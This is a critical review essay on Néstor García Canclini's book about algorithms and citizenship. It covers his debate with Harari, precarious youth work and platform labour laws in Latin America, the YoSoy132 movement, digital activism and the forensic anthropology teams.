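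García Canclini admires how radically Harari questions liberal democracy and finds his criticism of free will useful, but objects that he leaves out who owns the algorithms. When Harari writes that web designers try to please Google's search algorithm rather than human taste, García Canclini replies that Google is also a company that pays fines and blocks competitors. He argues that robots already influence what people choose in the supermarket and in politics because somebody programs them to. For him, it is more pressing to ask why so few governments and companies control robots than whether robots will break free by 2050.

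He applies the same reasoning to medicine and work. Harari expects automated diagnosis to free money for human doctors to do advanced research. García Canclini answers that private companies steer research towards profit and reward doctors for ordering unnecessary tests, so there is no guarantee that the companies would spend the savings on advanced research. If young people cannot find steady work, he wants to discuss not only automation but also the governments that loosened labour laws and the unions that failed to defend them.

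This is fair as a correction of emphasis, but only partly fair as a portrait of Harari. García Canclini concedes that Harari has a chapter on inequality, subtitled "Those who own the data own the future", though he complains that it is short. He objects that hackers could attack self-driving cars, but Harari makes an exception for viruses in the sentence García Canclini quotes. Harari also presents dataism as something to worry about, and his futures as possibilities rather than prophecies.

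One sentence in the book reverses a claim by Harari. It attributes to him the good news that algorithms will probably begin to manipulate people consciously. Harari wrote that this was *unlikely*, since algorithms have no consciousness. The book's next sentence, on his distinction between intelligence and consciousness, makes sense only if he thought it unlikely.

The two men's main claims are also compatible. Our driver can lose the habit of finding her own way, as Harari expects, while Google profits from her dependence, as García Canclini insists. García Canclini's reply adds somebody to hold responsible, but he is not always consistent. In the seventh chapter he writes that algorithmic operations replace human subjects and carry intention off "to the cloud", which is close to the view he rejects in Harari. The reply is also a little dated, because developers train today's chatbots instead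 of writing out their behaviour line by line, and cannot always predict what they will do. But companies still decide what to train them for and whom they should serve.

### Artificial intelligence seen from the south

García Canclini thinks that the future Harari describes looks different when seen from Latin America. A Mexican anthropologist who studies health in poor areas told him that millions of patients cannot afford mammograms or heart tests. They hope for a nearby health centre, or at least a general practitioner they can trust. Only a minority of people in such places can get excited about computerised hospitals.

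This is a good argument against assuming that everyone will benefit, but it leaves out the best opposing argument. In *21 Lessons* Harari suggests that a poor villager with a smartphone might one day get better medical care than the richest people do now. Where there is no doctor, even an imperfect diagnosis by phone could be worth having. Whether the villager gets one will depend on who pays for it and what they want in return, which brings us back to García Canclini's question.

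He also disputes Sadin's prediction that algorithms will remove social friction. Latin American criminals use stolen data to rob people and anticipate the police, so the same technology can make a society harder to govern. In Guadalajara, the authorities wanted to build Mexico's "creatópolis" by linking large, mostly American corporations with about 600 smaller firms, and they invited technicians at risk of losing their United States visas. The surrounding state of Jalisco had nine murders a day in early 2019, but the official plans did not address violence or the protection of personal data.

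In a comment on the book, Raúl Trejo told García Canclini that "nobody governs with data alone". Algorithms are a source of power, but those who have them also need others, such as laws, money, allies or guns. This is true everywhere, including California. García Canclini claims only that it is easier to see in Latin America, where the other sources often fail or fall into criminal hands.

### Fiat's invitation

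Companies also draw on what people invent. The anthropologist Carmen Bueno studied "open innovation", in which a company asks the public for ideas. In 2009 Fiat's Brazilian plant invited proposals for a compact, clean and comfortable city car. About 17,000 participants sent in 11,000 proposals, and six advanced to the next phase. They included wheels that turn 90 degrees for easier parking, cameras in place of side mirrors, and communication between cars to avoid crashes. Fiat never disclosed how it developed them.

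Bueno divides the process into the conception of ideas, their exploration and their commercial exploitation. She considers the first phase inclusive and democratic, and thinks the company then closes participation and expropriates the ideas it wants. García Canclini says the expropriation begins earlier, with the invitation, because the company already knows that it will eliminate nearly all the participants. He calls their contribution "self-exploitation with consensus".

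His reason is not quite good enough, because a poetry competition also eliminates nearly everyone, and the organisers do not steal the losing poems. But Bueno's evidence supports the conclusion in another way. Observers counted the huge response as a success in itself, and it gave Fiat the image of a company that listens to "creative communities", so Fiat gained something from all 17,000 people, including those whose ideas it threw away. Bueno is still right that something changes later, when the company takes control of particular inventions.

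### Who holds the power

The Fiat participants joined in willingly, as Waze users do. García Canclini therefore turns to the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who distinguished domination, which rulers impose, from hegemony, which wins consent by taking account of what the ruled need and want. Free services are very good at winning consent this way.

Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, García Canclini describes power as a contest among many forces rather than something that somebody at the top owns. Facebook, Amazon and "Mr Zuckerberg" are not solely responsible for the capture of information, he writes, because billions of users voluntarily take part. He suggests that networks are producing a "redistributed hegemony". People use them to share photographs, sell goods, pirate films and organise protests, often with mixed motives, and he thinks these ways of associating are neither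 hegemonic nor counter-hegemonic in advance.

This is hard to reconcile with his reply to Harari, where the key problem was that so few governments and companies control the systems. He admits that citizens' brief, scattered movements are weak beside corporations whose power is growing and centralised. One way to resolve the tension is to distinguish taking part in a system from making its rules. Millions of drivers supply Waze with its data, and any of them can report an accident, but Google decides what the app does with the reports. On this reading, Foucault helps explain why people cooperate but does not show that they are equal partners, and the company is still responsible for the rules.

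Motta (2021), in *Como exercer a cidadania no mundo dos algoritmos?*, emphasises concentration. He thinks the book would gain from Shoshana Zuboff's theory of "surveillance capitalism", in which companies extract data to predict people's behaviour, sell the predictions and use them to modify what people do. The theory would make the mechanism more precise by explaining what the companies gain from the bait. It would also make the argument depend more on prediction from personal data, though the chatbot experiments suggest this is not the only way to influence people.

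Motta also objects that capitalism erases cultural differences more than it adapts to them, whereas García Canclini stresses how companies tailor their offers to each group. Both descriptions fit Waze. It gives every driver a different route, but drivers in Mexico City, Buenos Aires and Frankfurt use the same app, and the same company sets its rules.

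## Precarious work and the citizenship that remains

Young Latin Americans generally handle apps and networks better than their parents do, yet their work is less secure, a paradox on which García Canclini builds a chapter. He writes that young people have had less time to lose anything but live with the most widespread forms of precarity, and he thinks their situation shows what capitalism will be like for a long time.

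His figures were already fairly old when he used them. In 2008 a study for CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for the region, found that young people had more schooling than adults but less access to jobs. They were quicker with new media, but fewer of them belonged to political parties. In 2010 the Ibero-American Youth Organisation reported that 82.4% of people aged 15 to 29 in Mexico, Colombia, Ecuador, Panama and Peru had informal jobs, against 50.3% of adults. Informal workers have no lasting contract, health cover or other benefits. A 2016 World Bank study counted more than 20 million young Latin Americans who were neither studying nor working, two thirds of them women.

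The World Bank study also linked the share of such young people in Mexico to the homicide rate between 2008 and 2013, especially in the border states. García Canclini suggests this is because people whom no employer wants come to feel dispensable, and gangs offer them money, at least for a while. But he does not treat the link as automatic, since others in the same position go into politics or create their own work.

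A degree gives limited protection against precarious work. Between 2010 and 2013, García Canclini and his colleagues studied young artists, musicians, writers and publishers in Mexico City and Madrid. Of the 175 creative workers they surveyed in Mexico City, only 19% made a living from art alone. The others taught, did administrative work or relied on their families. One visual artist had studied for nine years and spoke English and French, but could go three months without income between contracts. She did not expect anyone to lend her money for a car or give her leave if she became pregnant. The researchers chose this group because of its creative work, so the 19% is not an estimate for young Mexicans in general.

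### Life by projects

People who work like this move from one project to the next and stop expecting a career. García Canclini argues that political timescales are too long for them. Mexico elects a president for six years, and a party may ask its members to wait even longer for results. An illustrator who doesn't know what she will be living on in three months has little reason to plan around either. Unions also suit her poorly, because they developed around companies and laws that kept people in the same job for years. She may join a protest movement, but it is likely to be as short-lived as her contracts. He considers this mismatch between political calendars and fragile lives a key part of the de-citizenization of the young.

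This is plausible, but he does not compare how people with steady and unsteady jobs vote or organise, and some of his own material suggests otherwise. The Argentine psychoanalyst Ana María Fernández found much the same apathy and inability to make plans among middle- and upper-class students in Buenos Aires as among young people in extreme poverty, and job insecurity can hardly explain both. In France, the *intermittents*, performers who work on and off through the year, have protested repeatedly. They had a special scheme of social protection to defend, which Mexican illustrators do not. Insecure workers may find it easier to organise when a right they already have is under threat.

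Melo dos Santos (2023), in *O cidadão plasmado por aplicativos*, treats the praise of entrepreneurship as a way to tame young people and neutralise the conflict that mass precarity might otherwise cause. García Canclini is more ambivalent. He found that the people economists had seen as free entrepreneurs were anxious and exploiting themselves, but he also found cooperation. A young architect told him that when you can't solve a problem, you go to the colleague who can weld or the one who is very good at maths.

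### How much platforms changed

Algorithms cannot have caused most of this insecurity, and García Canclini does not claim that they did. The figure of 82.4% dates from 2010, and Uber did not start in Mexico City until 2013. When young Mexicans chose among several phrases in the 2005 National Youth Survey, the one they identified with most was that the future is so uncertain that it is better to live from day to day.

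Cheaper technology moves work from some people to others. A Spanish video artist told the researchers that projecting across three screens used to require renting a machine for at least €2,500 and paying an operator. He could now do it with his laptop, €300 of software and a €200 card. He was proud of this, but he also saw that he was taking somebody else's job.

García Canclini writes that platforms such as Uber set the pay, standards and rights of the people who work through them, and that mathematical formulas rate each worker. If a driver complains, a formula handles the complaint instead of an employee or a boss. An informal bricklayer may have no contract either, but he usually knows whom to complain to. The companies have no responsibility to national states or to their workers, and the Argentine researcher Sofía Scasserra observes that for many young people this is their first job.

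The claim that the companies have no responsibility fairly described much of the region in 2019, but several countries have since passed laws. Chile's, in effect since September 2022, covers both employees and self-employed platform workers and requires companies to keep a complaints channel where a worker can reach a person. Uruguay passed a law in February 2025 that gives drivers and couriers minimum protections, including information about the automated systems that affect them. Colombia's labour reform of June 2025 requires delivery platforms to pay 60% of self-employed couriers' health and pension contributions.

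Mexico's reform, in force since June 2025, treats platform workers as employees with full social security if they earn at least the minimum wage in a month. Those who earn less are covered only for accidents at work, so the law gives the least protection to people who live on several small incomes, as most of the Mexico City artists did. In Brazil, a 2024 government bill on drivers stalled, partly because many drivers opposed it.

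International rules have moved more slowly. In June 2025 the International Labour Conference, where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, chose to work towards a binding convention on platform work and set the final round of talks for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it. The European Union went further with a directive that forbids platforms from leaving dismissals to an algorithm. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

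These laws do not make the work well paid or lasting, but they are further evidence that states can regulate platforms.

### YoSoy132

García Canclini tests his hopes for new kinds of citizenship mainly on YoSoy132 ("I am number 132"), a Mexican student movement. It began on 11 May 2012, when Enrique Peña Nieto came to campaign at the Universidad Iberoamericana, an expensive private university in Mexico City. Peña Nieto was the presidential candidate of the PRI, the party that had ruled Mexico for most of the twentieth century. Students asked him about San Salvador Atenco, where police had violently put down a protest in 2006, while he was governor of the State of Mexico. He defended the police action, the students booed, and he fled and hid in a toilet.

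Television stations played the incident down and attributed it to outsiders. In reply, 131 students made a video showing their university cards, and supporters declared themselves the 132nd. Students from about 90 public and private universities joined. They held assemblies and marches, built links with workers' associations and Indigenous communities, and drew up an agenda for democratising the media. In June they organised their own debate between the presidential candidates. Three of the four took part, and Peña Nieto stayed away.

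The sociologists Nelson Arteaga and Javier Arzuaga, whom García Canclini cites, consulted polls suggesting that the movement had led one in ten citizens to change their vote. The figure doesn't show which candidates gained, and people sometimes misjudge what changed their minds. Peña Nieto won the election on 1 July.

The movement's other main demand was to break up two companies' control of television. A constitutional reform in 2013 seemed to grant it, but García Canclini writes that the detailed laws that followed confirmed the duopoly. This is slightly too bleak, since a third national network went on air in 2016, though it belonged to an established business group, which was not the change the students had wanted.

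García Canclini attributes YoSoy132's brief success to its ability to connect with people's feelings and ideas as events unfolded. The communication scholar Stefania Vicari, writing about the Arab Spring, argued that digital tools start such revolts but do not allow real conversation, so movements need the mass media to go further. He agrees in part, but thinks she underestimates the conversations people have on Facebook and YouTube. YoSoy132 is not enough to decide whether digital tools allow real conversation, because its members talked in assemblies as well as online.

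The case also fits his account of precarity rather badly. Students at an expensive private university started the movement, and their first complaints were about police violence and biased television, not jobs.

The Iberoamericana used the students' success to advertise itself, putting up billboards with a young face and the slogan "Yo soy Ibero". Coca-Cola did something similar in Spain with "Another world is possible", a slogan from the anti-austerity protests known as 15M. But former members of YoSoy132 went into community radio, human rights groups and online news. According to García Canclini, hundreds of the young people who supported the parents of the 43 students who disappeared in Iguala, Guerrero, in 2014 had learned to march in YoSoy132. If he is right, the movement influenced later activism despite its two defeats.

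### Hacking and its limits

Some discontented people no longer expect to change the system and decide to hack it. García Canclini uses the word very broadly, for any reuse of tools or information for purposes their makers did not intend. It includes free downloads, exchanges outside the market and even a "light" version, which is ignoring official institutions. This definition treats ignoring an election as something close to activism, which makes it hard to say what hacking achieves.

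García Canclini sees a more serious problem in the fact that conservatives hack too. After fire damaged Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, far-right accounts claimed that Muslims had celebrated and that there were plans for a mosque on the site. The writer Teju Cole compared Trump to a hacker who had found the weak point of the American political system, white resentment. We therefore can't judge from a movement's skill with networks whether it will expand anyone's rights.

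García Canclini is less careful about Telegram, which he lists among networks that nobody can spy on. He relies on the sociologist Manuel Castells, who wrote that Telegram keeps the encryption on users' phones rather than on its servers, but who also said he did not know whether it was as secure as its founders claimed. Telegram encrypts messages this way only in its optional "secret chats". Ordinary chats and all groups pass through servers to which the company holds the keys, so a protest movement's assemblies would get the weaker protection. WhatsApp, which belongs to Facebook's parent company, has encrypted messages between users' phones by default since 2016. After French police arrested Telegram's founder Pavel Durov in 2024, the company said it would give the authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests.

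*Verificado 19S* is a better example. After the earthquake of 19 September 2017 in Mexico (the book says the 17th, but the name refers to the 19th), volunteers collected reports of trapped people and missing supplies. The group's map and Twitter posts were useful because colleagues on the ground had confirmed the reports before the group published them.

A separate project, *Verificado 18*, applied similar methods to the 2018 election campaign. Journalists checked rumours that people sent in by WhatsApp, and the site had more than five million visits in four months. Its backers included Facebook, Google and Twitter. Their support makes the project an awkward example of independence from the corporations, though it need not have corrupted the work.

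### From movements to parties

Some movements become parties in response to being short-lived. García Canclini thinks YoSoy132 was right to refuse when liberal commentators told it to become a party, because the commentators had not understood its anger. He also thinks 15M was right to decide for itself when to become the Spanish party Podemos.

His Mexican example is Pedro Kumamoto, who came from a group called Wikipolítica and campaigned with hardly any money. Kumamoto won a seat in Jalisco's state congress in 2015 and lost when he ran for the federal Senate in 2018, though the book says he became a senator. The difference matters because an independent with no money can win over one district much more easily than a state of some eight million people. García Canclini attributes the 2018 defeat to lack of funds. Kumamoto drew another lesson, that independent candidacies are fleeting and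 that his group needed an institution that would outlast one election and one person. The group founded a local party, Futuro. In 2024 he ran for mayor of Zapopan in alliance with the governing party, Morena, and lost again.

Elsewhere such parties have gone much further than he could have known in 2019. Podemos entered Spain's government in 2020, although it was down to five seats in parliament after the 2023 election. Gabriel Boric, one of the Chilean student leaders whose election to Congress the book mentions, was president from 2022 to 2026, and José Antonio Kast, a right-wing opponent, succeeded him. Movements that begin in street protest can clearly reach high office, but it is harder for them to stay there and to pass power to someone who shares their aims.

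The pirate parties campaign for free circulation of knowledge and direct democracy. An Icelandic member of parliament said they were there to distribute power rather than win it. In Germany, they won 8.9% of the vote in Berlin in 2011 and later held 45 seats in state parliaments, but they had lost them all by 2017.

### The forensic teams

Of the organisations discussed in the book, the forensic anthropology teams have lasted longest. The first began in Argentina in the 1980s to find and identify people the dictatorship had killed, and others followed in Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Uruguay. By García Canclini's count, the Argentine researchers had identified 780 people. The teams work directly against what he considers the most radical form of de-citizenization by giving murdered people back their names.

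They also use data in a way that little else in the book would lead us to expect. Luis Fondebrider, then the Argentine team's president, explained in an interview that a physicist was helping them link disappeared people by places, dates and political ties, and number each link by its importance. An advertising company might use similar methods to sort people into groups, but the team uses them to find one particular person. The team also spends much of its time listening to families, which Fondebrider found harder than digging up graves.

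García Canclini overstates one result when he says the teams cleared up the crime against the 43 students from the Ayotzinapa teachers' college. The Argentine experts made a narrower but important contribution in 2016, when they rejected the government's story that criminals had burned all the bodies at a rubbish dump. By 2021, laboratories had identified the remains of only three students.

The teams' long history shows that citizens can keep up a cause for decades, but their example may be hard to copy. They have professional staff, scientific methods and relatives who will not give up. They also need governments to open graves and archives. Mexico's government began opening more of them after December 2018, but it also cut state funding for organisations that supported the families.

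### Kant's questions under surveillance

The epilogue, "Emancipating Oneself under Hypervigilance", takes up the four questions Immanuel Kant used to sum up philosophy: what can I know, what ought I to do, what may I hope, and what is the human being? García Canclini puts them in the plural because he is asking about people who vote, join movements and use networks while others watch them.

García Canclini says the internet lets people combine knowledge from different disciplines and cultures, but companies and governments hide what citizens most need to know. Even when information is public, it may change little. In Guatemala, a United Nations-backed commission against impunity brought 73 cases involving more than 800 people, and courts issued over 300 convictions. When the evidence reached relatives of President Jimmy Morales, he expelled the commission's head. People already knew a good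 deal but lacked the power to act on it, so more transparency would not have solved the problem.

García Canclini proposes a citizenship "of trial, of testing and flexible cooperation", in which people form independent associations and press states and regional bodies to act, as the forensic teams do. He also wants public institutions to work with the film and music festivals that young people already run. This is sensible, but festivals will not secure sick pay for couriers, and he doesn't say which demands should come first.

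In discussing hope, García Canclini compares citizens to viewers of a television series who want an ending but don't want anyone to give it away. Asked whether he is an optimist or a pessimist, he prefers "anti-sceptic". He argues that people need something to hope for but should demand evidence from anyone who offers it. He therefore asks governments to spend more on science, and complains that Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Mexico have promised for decades to raise that spending to 1% of national income but never have, although Brazil had already passed that level.

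García Canclini gives no single answer to what humans are. People can hold several passports, live in several languages and identify with more than one group, and he thinks a citizenship that expects them all to be alike will fail. The difficulty is in forming alliances across these differences, and his own examples show how quickly such alliances break up.

Melo dos Santos credits García Canclini with refusing to generalise about why people turn to "exceptional" leaders before anyone has studied the separate cases, but notes that he does little to develop the idea that a world without a unifying story helps messianic politicians. This gap matters because those politicians are the main competitors of the movements he discusses for the support of the same discontented people. De la Torre, in *Reseña del libro Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos*, values the book for asking new questions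 that have no answers yet. The keywords of García Hernández (2020), *Ciudadanos reemplazados por algoritmos by Néstor García Canclini (Book Review)*, include de-citizenization, depoliticization and deglobalization, but no word for recovery.

García Canclini's remedies are least developed on voting. Earlier in the book he calls the vote an almost empty identity. In the epilogue he would still use it "when it is worth it", but he does not explain how to tell when that is. He would also use participatory budgets and protests, though he is more attracted to movements that keep renewing their leaders and strategies.

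Guatemala suggests one answer. The commission closed in September 2019, two months after García Canclini finished the book. But some of the people who had protested against corruption in 2015 later formed a party, Semilla. Its candidate, Bernardo Arévalo, won the presidency in 2023. Prosecutors tried to overturn the result, and Indigenous organisations blocked roads for weeks to defend it. Arévalo took office in January 2024.
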